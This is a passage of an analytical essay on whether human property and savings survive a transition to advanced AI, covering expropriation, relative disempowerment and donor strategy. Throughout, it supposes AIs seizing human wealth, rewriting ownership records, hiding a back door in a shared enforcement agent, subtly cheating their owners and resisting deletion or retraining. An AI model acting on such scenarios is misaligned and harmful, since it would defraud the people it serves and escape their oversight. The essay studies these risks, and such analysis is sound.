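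Assadi's hardest case is Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually lost much of their technology. When the British arrived around 1800, he writes, they found no authorities to negotiate with. The British killed most of the Tasmanians in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where their numbers dwindled. He accepts this as the most plausible example of a total expropriation that clearly benefited the expropriators.

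He concludes that the danger is greatest if a separate and immensely powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society. If different AIs develop gradually inside mixed organisations, he expects their relationship with humans to be more like Amazon's with a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is vastly more sophisticated, but it doesn't take the man's cart. However, the man can also go to a court that Amazon doesn't run.

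### How many AIs, and how fast?

A single AI that could defeat everyone else would have nobody to fear, and Assadi agrees that his argument would not apply to it. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this outcome plausible. It adds that several AIs might jointly build one successor to pursue all their goals, or merge their minds to avoid competing.

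The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that millions of copies of one AI system would behave as a single actor if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. A billion AI agents built on three companies' models might therefore amount to only three parties, which could divide up human wealth much more easily than thousands could.

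Speed matters because a fast enough takeoff could leave one system in charge before the others caught up. The usual route to such a takeoff is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research drive very fast progress. Assadi considers a version in which only the software improves, because there is no time to build many more chips. Following a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, he uses a number r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

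Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling software efficiency doubles the pace of research. Suppose also that the first doubling of total research effort takes a year. If r is 2, that doubling makes software four times as efficient. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the work goes four times as fast, so it takes about six months, and the one after that takes about three. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

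Estimates of r are very noisy. For soybean yields r is below 1, while estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5. Assadi most trusts the estimate for computer chess, which is the lowest. He gives even odds that r has recently been above 1 in AI. But AI progress over that period came with ever more chips and data. In a software explosion, the number of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to produce the data themselves, so he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5% to 10%.

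Nearly all the difference between 50% and Assadi's final figure comes from one judgement about how a fixed supply of chips and self-generated data would affect research. He made it around the start of 2026, and some of his supporting examples, such as AI's trouble with booking flights, quickly became outdated. If Aschenbrenner's forecasts are right, Assadi's estimate is far too low, but those forecasts rest partly on an assumed curve.

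AI already helps with research about AI. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni used Claude for literature review and mathematical analysis in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (November 2026). But even a laboratory where AI did all the research would show only that the feedback loop existed. To find out whether r was above 1, someone would still have to measure how much software improved while the supply of chips stayed the same. Until someone does, 5% to 10% seems too confident. A boom that also used new chips could be fast enough to cause trouble too.

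Assadi's argument also assumes that AIs will coordinate imperfectly, and this part of it is stronger. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree when each has private information or can't commit to keeping an agreement. AIs may not be able to solve this by showing one another their code, as some people expect, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs themselves. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreements, although one party might hide a back door in it.

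That makes perfect coordination unlikely. But robbing humans might take only one agreement, about one group, among AIs that still quarrelled about everything else.

### Why not draw the line at "human"?

AIs could agree to respect each other's property and ignore ours. Assadi sees this as a rival focal point but gives reasons to doubt that they would choose it. Most natural ways to divide the world into groups never lead to war. Coalitions might mix humans and AIs, or set some AIs against others, and today's models don't seem to have an alien culture that would unite them against people. He thinks the division between humans and AIs would matter most if we denied AIs any rights. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the remaining French.

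These answers support the claim that AIs wouldn't exterminate us better than the claim that they would keep paying our dividends. If AIs ran the share registers and the courts, they could take people's shares without a war by changing the records and refusing to hear complaints.

Many societies have protected property for some people and denied it to others. American law did so for generations under slavery, and white owners didn't conclude that they would lose their own property next. Zvi expects AIs to end up doing something similar if humans are slow to lose their wealth, because groups with a lot of money and little power have often been treated this way.

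Portugal's Inquisition supports both sides. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who says it targeted merchants from families of Jewish converts, partly because they were rich, and used their assets to find more victims. When it jailed a merchant, his creditors couldn't recover their loans, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. Seizing one group's property damaged everyone's business, as Assadi would predict, but the Inquisition continued despite the damage.

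"Human" is also an unusually clear category, and no AI could fall into it. But every AI will one day be obsolete. Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview with Assadi, discusses AI retirement, which suggests a reason for AIs to hesitate. An ageing AI living on its savings would have cause to worry if AIs took human property because the owners no longer produced anything, but not if they took it because the owners were human. It is hard to see how anyone could predict which lesson AIs would draw.

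Giving AIs rights might not ensure that they respect human property. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the computing power they need to exist. It argues that AIs would value these rights as protection against one another as well as against humans. That seems plausible, but AIs could protect one another's property without protecting humans' property.

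### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property, but their argument relies on trade. They start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property and the owner can delete or retrain it at will. An AI with its own goals would have reason to prevent that, and the owner would have reason to act first. They model this conflict as a game between humans and AIs, and say that the order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers.

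| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though both would prefer the 3,000 they would each get from peace.

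A right not to be deleted helps only in some versions of the game. With the payoffs above, humans could promise the AIs 1,500 for obeying and keep 3,500, and neither side would do better by acting differently. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal would work, because humans need to keep more than 3,000 and the AIs need more than 1,000.

Salib and Goldstein favor giving AIs rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it. But courts can enforce ordinary deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. Without a contract, each side does best by taking the goods and not paying. An enforceable contract makes honest trade the better choice, with a payoff of 3 rather than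 2 for cheating in their example, and the two sides can then trade again.

After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. Peace then becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains one too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would help both sides expect peace.

Their model ignores impatience. They say impatience would in general only raise the number of trades required, but that isn't true if the parties are impatient enough. With one trade a day, all future trades together are worth about 22,000 at an interest rate of 5% a year, but only about 2,300 at the 61% that the Ramsey rule gave for a 30% boom. Attacking would be worth more than trading at any rate above roughly 25%. More trades, or trades that grew with the economy, would raise that threshold.

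The larger limit is that humans need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay useful to AIs that are better than people at everything. An AI short of chips might hire people to look after its servers, which would free its chips for more valuable work. But an AI short of energy would do better to let people starve, since people use energy. AIs might also buy things that people own, but only until they had bought them all. If human labour lost all its value after that, Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would do best to seize whatever people had left.

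A second limit applies to the most powerful AI systems. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan suggested that a side sure of winning a war wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib agreed.

Assadi's proposal differs from Salib and Goldstein's mainly in that it doesn't require humans to remain useful trading partners. He thinks AIs would protect property even after human work became worthless. Salib and Goldstein also take the AIs' goals as given, while Assadi expects property rights to push companies to improve those goals. And they model AIs as one player, an assumption under which Assadi's argument would fail, because a lone AI can't fear that its own property will be taken next. For a patient donor, his proposal covers the period that matters most, when people live on capital alone, but it has less evidence behind it.

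### What if humans have no leverage left?

Mohseni's model shows how little might protect people by then. In it, an AI that doesn't care about humans leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if

**d + c > h**

Here d is the fraction of its output the AI would lose without human help, c is the loss humans could inflict on it if talks broke down, as a fraction of its maximum output, and h is the share of resources humans need to match their old standard of living. If d is 6%, c is 3% and h is 10%, people end up worse off. Full automation would reduce d to zero, and c would shrink as the AI's output grew, unless people found ways to threaten it with ever larger losses.

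Hanson would answer that law can protect the weak even when they have no leverage of their own. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, its attitude to humans matters as much as the first one's. The alternative is to build the constraint into the AI, which is a form of alignment.

Assadi might say that the AIs would enforce the law to protect themselves. Mohseni also analyzes this case, in a version of the model where AIs that keep more resources multiply faster. Suppose law-abiding AIs leave 5% of resources to humans and robbers leave nothing. If the other AIs catch a robber 20% of the time and take half of what it has, its expected loss is 10%. That is more than the 5% law-abiding AIs give up, so robbers die out when they are rare. But if the AIs doing the policing come from the same population, the chance of being caught falls as robbers spread.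 Once more than half of the AIs are robbers, their expected loss drops below 5% and robbers take over.

Mohseni accepts that growth could reduce the share of resources needed to look after people, so an AI wouldn't have to care about them as much to leave them comfortable. This might protect a modest pension, but it would do much less for a fund that had grown to own a noticeable share of the world's wealth, since AIs could take nearly all of the fund and still leave everyone well fed.

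## Could people keep legal title and still lose their share of wealth?

AI systems could honour every deed and share certificate, and people might still end up owning very little of the world's wealth. This would happen if new wealth went to others faster than people's existing wealth grew.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge responds to people who expect humanity to live comfortably off the income from machines it owns. He assumes a slow, peaceful transition that starts with people owning all the capital, and gives five reasons why their share would still shrink.

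### How old owners fall behind

Millidge first argues that the main form of capital can change. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, which gave a steady yield that was hard to raise. Factories, canals and railways were riskier, but they earned more and could expand much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook the landowners. After the transition, the most valuable capital might be computing power, AI systems or something that doesn't exist yet, and owning today's assets doesn't give anyone a claim on it.

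His second reason is that it is hard to buy a share of the whole economy. An index fund holds companies that are already large, while most of the growth during rapid technological change goes to new ones. Many new companies also need little outside money. For example, an industrialist could buy one mill with a small loan and use its profits to buy the next, without selling a stake to investors.

Third, investors can't capture all the value their money creates, because they don't know exactly how much each borrower could pay. Feudal landlords came close, because they knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus. A landlord who let a site to a factory owner knew much less about what the factory would earn. Suppose an AI-run business could pay investors $1 million a year, but the investors think it can pay only $700,000. The business keeps at least $300,000,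 and if the law lets the AI own property, the AI can start investing for itself.

Fourth, the losses compound. Millidge calls keeping ownership of a growing economy "essentially mathematically impossible" unless the existing owners capture 100% of the new value. That is true eventually, but how fast their share falls depends heavily on how much of the new value they miss. If the original owners get 99% of the new wealth their capital produces each time the economy doubles, their share falls to 99.5% after one doubling and takes 138 doublings to fall to half. If they get only 50%, their share is 75% after one doubling and 42% after three.

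Millidge guesses that incumbents today capture less than half. The rest goes to other people, such as founders and employees, so his guess is more worrying for someone who already has savings than for humanity as a whole, at least while AIs can't legally own anything.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is the decline of the aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power. Within one or two centuries, it had at most a minor role. He acknowledges that the decline was violent in many countries but says it was peaceful in others.

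Britain is the obvious example of landowners losing their share of wealth peacefully. Its great landowners were still among the richest people in the country in the 1870s, about a century after industrialisation began, and had lost ground mainly because other kinds of wealth were growing faster. Cheap grain from North America then pushed down farm rents. Heavy taxes came later still. The death duty of 1894 had a top rate of 8%, which reached 40% in 1919. The House of Lords lost its veto over legislation in 1911. This order of events suggests that new wealth caused most of the early relative decline, and that taxes, politics and falling rents did more to break up the estates afterwards. France and Russia are poor evidence for a peaceful decline because revolutionaries there took a great deal of land by force.

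Some landowners profited greatly from industry. The third Duke of Bridgewater built a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and it made him one of the richest men in Britain. The Grosvenor family owned fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and still has a vast fortune. Luck played a large part, since these families happened to own coal or building land near London, which were in high demand as the economy industrialized. To keep its share of wealth, a family with only wheat fields would have had to sell some of them and buy railway shares.

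LessWrong readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about the parallel. One said that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Another replied that this counts only the survivors. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2% of its population, and few of their descendants live off land today. Many of those nobles were never rich, though, so neither argument shows what happened to a typical large fortune.

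The parallel shows that a dominant class can lose its share of wealth while the courts still protect its property. But the newcomers in that case were human, and some of their money went to the old class through marriage. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, and her family's railway fortune paid for repairs to Blenheim Palace. Wealth owned by AIs would be much less likely to return to people in this way.

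### When owners can't judge what they own

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Jan Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to five-year-olds dealing with adults. A child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. She also knows so little about the world that any adult could cheat her in a trade. Societies protect children by law, and Kulveit thinks adults might need similar protection from AIs. The laws that shield children from bad bargains also stop them from managing their own money, and similar laws might do the same to adults.

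An owner can lose a lot of money without being lied to if other buyers know more than she does. Suppose ten new companies are for sale, five worth $150 million each and five worth $50 million each. AI buyers can tell which is which. A human buyer can't, so she offers the average, $100 million, for each. The AIs outbid her for the five good companies, so she buys only the five bad ones and loses half the money she spent.

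Overcharging reduces wealth more slowly. A manager who hid costs of 2% a year would do about as much damage as a 2% annual wealth tax, which after fifty years leaves a fund with less than half of what it could have grown to.

Whoever runs a company can also take value from small shareholders without touching their shares. Managers might pay themselves large salaries instead of paying dividends, or sell a valuable subsidiary cheaply to a firm they own. Shareholders can sue over this today, but they have to find out about it and prove it. Kulveit points out that property often amounts to a row in a database that a state or a company runs. If AIs kept the database and also wrote the accounts, owners might not know they had lost anything.

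### How a small difference in growth adds up

Kulveit expects the human share of capital to go to zero because he expects AIs to be better investors than people. Zvi reports this view and largely shares it.

Suppose AIs start with 1% of all capital and people with 99%. AI-owned capital grows by 30% a year and human-owned capital by 20%. After t years,

**AI-owned capital / human-owned capital = (1/99) × (1.30/1.20)^t**

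The two shares are equal when (1.30/1.20)^t is 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.20), or about 57 years. People would notice little for a long time, because they would still own 90% of everything after 30 years. Their share would then fall to 14% by year 80 and 3% by year 100.

A wider gap brings the crossing much closer. In this table, human-owned capital always grows by 20% a year.

| Growth of AI-owned capital | Years until the two are equal | Human-owned capital by then |
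|---|---|---|
| 25% | 113 | 820 million times the start |
| 30% | 57 | 35,000 times |
| 40% | 30 | 230 times |
| 60% | 16 | 18 times |
| 100% | 9 | 5 times |

Limiting how much AIs own at the start would help only modestly. Cutting their initial share tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would lengthen the 30% case from 57 years to 86.

People's share of wealth could fall even if AIs were no better at investing. For example, all capital might earn 30% a year, while people spend 10% of their wealth each year and AIs spend nothing. This extends Trammell and Patel's argument that wealth eventually goes to whoever saves most, since AIs might save more than any human family. But people who were thousands of times richer could live very well on a much smaller fraction of their wealth. If they spent 1% a year instead of 10%, AIs' wealth would take about 595 years to equal theirs.

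A patient fund could increase its share of wealth even while humanity as a whole lost share. Suppose AIs start with 1% of the world's capital and a fund starts with 0.01%. If the fund earns the same 30% return as the AIs and spends nothing, it will stay a hundredth the size of their holdings. When the AIs own nearly everything, the fund will own close to 1%, about a hundred times its starting share. The trustees would need access to the same investments as the AIs, and they would have to keep putting off spending while other people's share of the world's capital shrank.

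Kulveit complains that economists often leave out whether AIs own capital, and cites Trammell and Patel's essay as an example. If an analysis takes for granted ten assumptions that could each reverse its result, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the analysis holds in only 0.6% of cases. This warning is fair, but it also applies to his own forecast. For the human share of wealth to approach zero peacefully, AIs must be able to own capital, their capital must keep growing faster than ours, and governments must allow this. If these conditions were independent and each had a 60% chance, all three would hold about 22% of the time.

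### Shares that carry little control

Millidge's fifth reason is that owners have little power over the companies they own. Managers know the business from the inside, while an investor with small stakes in thousands of companies has no reason to study any one of them. He expects the problem to get much worse when AIs run companies, and thinks people could lose practical control long before they lose most of their wealth.

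Companies can already be set up so that control is separate from ownership. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Each public share carries one vote. According to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, a single "Class F" share will carry 50.1% of the voting power. That share will belong to a company whose members are seven people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so an investor who bought every share on offer could still be outvoted.

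The seven are Anthropic's co-founders, and their special share covers general shareholder matters. A separate trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It is meant to keep the company to its public mission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg reports that they can do this without losing their majority of the vote.

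Founders of other technology companies have similar powers. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*.

None of this reduces an outside shareholder's legal claim on Anthropic's profits, and humans still control the company. Some donors may even prefer this arrangement, because it could stop investors from pushing the company to put profit ahead of safety. But shareholders with a minority of the votes depend on others to decide how much to pay out and whether to issue more shares. According to the LessWrong user loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, Anthropic's board could issue additional authorised shares by a simple majority before the filing. Some kinds of share issue triggered protections against dilution unless a director chosen by one group of investors approved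 the issue.

Issuing new shares does not harm existing owners if the buyers pay a fair price. But if a company with 100 shares gives away 25 more, each existing stake loses a fifth of its value. An AI that advised the board on issuing shares could affect a shareholder's wealth more than any vote she cast.

### From less wealth to less influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat the loss of wealth as one part of a wider loss of influence. Like L Rudolf L, they think states have looked after their citizens largely because they needed them, and they apply the same reasoning to economies and cultures. They expect that as AIs replace people, firms that insist on human oversight will lose to firms that don't. People could lose influence this way without any AI planning a takeover, even if each AI did just what its user asked.

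A loss in one area can then cause losses in others. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for rules that favour it. Government payments may replace people's lost income but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. In the savings formula, p, the chance that a claim survives, might fall along with people's share of wealth, because they would have less power to defend what they still owned.

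Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms. Absolute disempowerment could happen if AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if suppliers stopped making things for human customers who had become a tiny part of the market.

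They also propose measuring the AI share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, which could give savers a useful warning. In the compounding example, a 90% human share after 30 years would look reassuring to anyone who didn't know the two growth rates.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The compounding example likewise depends on the gap in growth lasting 57 years. A war, a political backlash or a shortage of energy could close the gap well before then.

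### Could people hold on to their share?

Index funds are the easiest way to protect a share of wealth, but they miss companies that stay private. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* notes that far fewer companies have gone public since 2021, and that Databricks, a data company, raised $4 billion privately in its Series L round. Even a fund that held every company open to investors would own no part of a business that an AI had built from its own profits.

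People could also hire AIs to invest for them. Astral Codex Ten suggests that everyone's AI adviser might be equally good, in which case all fortunes would grow at the same rate. One of Millidge's LessWrong readers went further, arguing that if people could build competitive AIs that were fully loyal to them, it would be like an industrial revolution in which aristocrats had industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them, in proportion to their share of the capital. Loyal AIs could judge companies, bargain with borrowers and watch the managers, which would deal with most of Millidge's reasons.

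This would all depend on the AIs being loyal, which the owner might not be able to check. An adviser that subtly favoured its maker's products could cost her the 2% a year in the earlier example. Even good advice wouldn't help people who kept spending a larger share of their wealth than AIs did.

Millidge would rather prevent AIs from becoming independent owners. He wants to stop populations of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he thinks companies have little direct reason to build them. A LessWrong reader disagreed, because an employee who can pursue long-term goals is usually worth more than one who can't. The same is probably true of AI agents, so a ban would face strong commercial pressure.

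It might also have a drawback. Assadi wants AIs to own property so that they have a reason to respect ours, but their ownership would also start the compounding. A tax might be a compromise. In the 30% example, taking about 7.7% of AI-owned capital at the end of each year would cut its growth to 20% and keep the shares constant. But the government would have to find the capital, and an AI that ran a company for a human owner who never intervened would not show up as an owner.

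Savers might also accept a smaller share. Millidge expects people to live much better during this period, and thinks it could last for decades or centuries. He suggests a minor rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord was several hundred years ago. In the example, people own 35,000 times as much as they did at the start by the time the AIs catch up with them. Another reader thought a peaceful loss of share needn't be bad if AIs deserve moral concern, much as parents don't usually mind their children inheriting the world.

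A smaller share of wealth would hurt most if a donor wanted something in fixed supply, such as land. If AIs bid up the price of land by 30% a year, a fund that grew by 20% a year could buy 45% as much land after ten years as at the start, and 1% as much after 57 years. A charity that bought rainforest to protect it would be bidding against those AIs.

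## Would money matter beside the direction the transition takes?

Suppose courts honour the donor's claim, no tax or coup takes her shares, and her fund grows as fast as everyone else's. Even then, u, the good that a dollar does later compared with a dollar now, could be close to zero. The world might be so rich that charities have little left to buy, or people might have made the choices that shape the far future while her money was still invested.

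### Musk's case against saving

Elon Musk makes the first claim bluntly. He told The Economist in July 2026 that "money won't matter" by 2036 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). He reasons that people want money only for goods and services, and that robots and AI will produce more of both than anyone could consume. In January he told podcast listeners not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, Fortune reported. He has since written on X that saving for the distant future is "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance" (quoted in Pavithran 2026, *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*).

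Musk's other statements are hard to reconcile with his prediction that money won't matter. In April he proposed a "universal high income", in which the government would send people money to make up for lost jobs. That would be an odd policy if money had stopped mattering. *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that he also warned in the July interview that humans may no longer be in charge by 2036. If so, savers should worry about losing their property, even if goods are plentiful.

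Economists mostly reply that some things will stay scarce. Fredrik NG Andersson of Lund University takes the idea seriously but points out that robots can't make more land in central Stockholm, and that people's time and attention will remain limited. Robots and data centres also need metals and a lot of electricity. Andersson says in *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* (Gudmundsson, 2026) that people can't all have a beachfront plot or a Van Gogh, however rich they become. The Daily Economy's *Even Elon’s Techno-Utopia Won’t Make Money Meaningless* adds status and political influence to the list. Fortune (2026) reported that the economist Ioana Marinescu doubts the timetable because robots are still expensive and hard to produce at scale.

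These are good reasons to think that prices will exist in 2036, but weaker reasons for an altruist to save. Donors mostly save to provide things like food, medicine and housing, which robots might make very cheap, rather than to buy scarce goods like a Van Gogh. So even if Musk is wrong about money in general, he could be nearly right about a fund for buying mosquito nets.

The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Musk's prediction that money won't matter, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He thinks a small elite could thrive while everyone else struggled, and that better technology wouldn't determine who gets what. So it matters a lot to donors whether other people would share their new wealth with the poor.

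### How much growth would end poverty?

L Rudolf L expects money to matter more than ever, but he thinks a small part of it could end material poverty. He imagines an unpromising case in which only the United States gets rich from AI, its government gives nothing to the rest of the world, and American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to foreigners. He calculates that for this 1% to give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000, the billionaires' wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold, measured by what it can buy to meet human needs.

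A 70,000-fold rise is about sixteen doublings. It would take 165 years at 7% annual growth, about 42 years at 30%, and about eight years if wealth doubled every six months.

The target is also generous. His figures imply that 1% of American billionaire wealth is about $57 billion today. Giving $10,000 each to the world's 800 million poorest people would cost $8 trillion, about 140 times as much. The 1% would have to double seven times to cover this, which takes 19 years at 30% growth.

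This could happen without billionaires becoming much kinder. They hold about $16 trillion worldwide and give away around $50 billion a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill. That is 1% of their wealth about every three years, although only some of it goes to poor people abroad.

A fund saved to relieve poverty might therefore become available when poverty had nearly disappeared. If the fund grew as fast as the billionaires' wealth, $1 million would become $70 billion, enough to give $500,000 to each of 140,000 people. But in a world that rich, hardly anyone would need the money unless everybody else had refused to help.

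That possibility is hard to dismiss because the fund would be so large. Suppose the donor sees a 10% chance that a world with 70,000 times the wealth still leaves many people poor. Allowing for that chance, $1 million saved now would on average let her give $500,000 each to 14,000 people, while $1 million spent today at Bouchard's price of $5,500 would save about 180 lives. The two benefits are different in kind, but saving the money isn't obviously worse.

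The 10% is the weak point. If people stayed poor amid such wealth, the most likely cause would be a government that kept help from reaching them, and that government would probably block her help too. She would need to find people whom money could reach but nobody else had chosen to help. If she waits, her money also can't help a child who will die of malaria next year.

Some needs might stay expensive, which would leave more for the fund to pay for. Coey (2026) speculates that people in a world with well-behaved AGI will spend much of their income on living longer. He draws on a 2007 paper by Hall and Jones, who argued that another car or television adds less to people's well-being as they get richer, while another year of life keeps its value. If long life were expensive, poor people might be well housed and fed but still die centuries before the rich.

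### Aims that are soon satisfied and aims that are not

Once nobody has malaria, another billion dollars adds nothing to the goal of ending it, whereas the goal of having as many beings as possible live well has no finishing point.

Spending on personal comfort is more like spending on malaria, in that extra money eventually adds little. A commenter under L Rudolf L's essay calculated how little, using the common assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If spending $1 a day counts as zero, spending $1,000 a day gives about 7 units. The owner of a galaxy, spending perhaps $10³⁰ a day, gets 69, which is only ten times as much wellbeing for 10²⁷ times the money. Another commenter thought even this overstated the benefit of great wealth, since most people would guess that going from $10,000 a year to $20,000 helps more than going from $1 billion to $2 billion.

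For an open-ended aim, the good done may be proportional to the resources used. The donor's share of world wealth then matters far more than the amount she has saved. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* notes that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. If wealth buys them, someone with a millionth of all wealth might end up with a millionth of the reachable universe.

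This suggests that very rich people would give away a larger share of their income as they got richer. Suppose a man spends the first $10 million of his income each year on himself and gives away the rest, because beyond that point he values helping strangers more than buying another yacht. With the same preferences, he would give away 9% of an $11 million income and 99.9% of a $10 billion income.

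Moorhouse and MacAskill give this argument some weight but don't rely on it. Today's billionaires are already far richer than comfort requires, yet they give only about 6% of their investment income, assuming a 5% return after inflation. Selfish aims can also be open-ended. Someone might want a thousand blissful copies of himself, a collection of galaxies for the sake of owning them, or more galaxy-sized artworks than his rival. Extreme wealth would favour whichever aims are hardest to satisfy, and these may not be altruistic.

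### If others want the same thing

The case for saving looks weak when a donor expects the people who will later be in charge to share her aims. If those aims are easily satisfied, these people will probably have paid for them before her fund is needed.

With an open-ended aim the reasoning is less direct, because other people's spending doesn't make hers any less useful. A thousandth galaxy of happy lives is worth as much as the first. But what others will spend does affect how much good she could do by acting now instead of saving. If future owners will put half of everything into her aim, she can do enormous good now by making sure that such a future arrives, and her own fund would be tiny by comparison. If nobody will share her aim, the future will contain almost nothing she wants except what she pays for herself, so she has a real case for keeping the money.

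Another commenter under the essay estimated that less than 3% of income today goes to broadly altruistic causes, and only a minuscule part of that to the far future. If this continued, few people would be saving for the far future, and most of the rival savings that worried Kokotajlo would be spent on other things.

Two people who seem to agree because they both want the greatest possible wellbeing could still disagree about what wellbeing is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brains or computers produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if no objective moral facts settle such questions, there is little reason to expect different people to arrive at the same answers. A donor who trusted her successors to "do the most good" might therefore get a universe she considers mostly wasted. The same risk applies to relying on trustees to interpret her wishes a century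 from now.

Even an aim that nearly everybody shares can be underfunded. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar given to a shared cause as much as one cent spent on a project of their own. None of them will give alone. But if they all agree to give a dollar, the cause receives $1,000, which is worth $10 to each of them. With only 50 people, each would get 50 cents of value for their dollar, so they would refuse. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* concludes that the gains from such agreements are larger when more people share power, and suggests using taxes to arrange them. The agreements would not work if people's values had nothing in common.

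A private fund could help the shared cause if no agreement were reached. If one were reached, taxes would probably provide far more money than the fund could. Someone with a popular aim might do better to spend money now on keeping power widely spread.

### A break-even for influence

A donor with $1 billion owns about two millionths of the world's roughly $500 trillion in wealth. If she kept that share through the transition, she would later decide how two millionths of all resources are used. Spending the billion now would be better if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than two in a million.

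The answer is strikingly small, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Her savings survive for certain, and her share of world wealth stays the same.
- Shares of wealth become shares of all the matter and energy that anyone will ever use.
- The good done is proportional to the resources used.
- In the good outcome, everything goes to the use she thinks best. In the bad one, nothing does except what she owns.
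- Her saved share adds its full two millionths in either outcome.
- Spending the billion now has no effect except to change the odds.
- She cares only about the average result, so a tiny chance of an enormous gain is as good to her as a certain small one.

The fifth assumption makes saving look more useful than it is. In the good outcome, everyone else is already doing what she wants, so her fund adds nothing. In the worst of the bad outcomes, such as a takeover by AI systems, she may own nothing. Her fund makes a difference only if property rights survive but most property is used badly.

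A slightly more general version is

**break-even = w × k × q / v**

Here w is her share of wealth today, k is the factor by which that share multiplies before she uses it, and q is the chance that the fund survives into a world where it adds something. v is how much better the good outcome is than the bad one, as a fraction of the value of the best possible use of everything.

| Assumptions changed | Rise in the chance of a good outcome needed to justify spending |
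|---|---|
| None | 2 in a million |
| Her fund adds something in only a third of cases (q = 1/3) | 0.7 in a million |
| Her share grows tenfold (k = 10) | 20 in a million |
| The good outcome puts only 1% of resources to their best use (v = 0.01) | 200 in a million |
| Her share grows tenfold and v = 0.01 | 2,000 in a million |

The commenter who gave the 3% figure guessed that an extra $10 billion for AI safety might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. If the effect is proportional to spending, $1 billion would reduce the risk by 1,000 in a million, which is 500 times the basic break-even but half the figure in the last row.

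The guess about AI safety is not based on any measurement and could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The conclusions in the first three rows would hold even if the guess were wrong by a factor of ten, but those in the last two would not. So the argument for spending is strong for a donor who thinks a good outcome would be close to ideal, but much less secure for one who thinks even good outcomes would waste nearly all their potential value.

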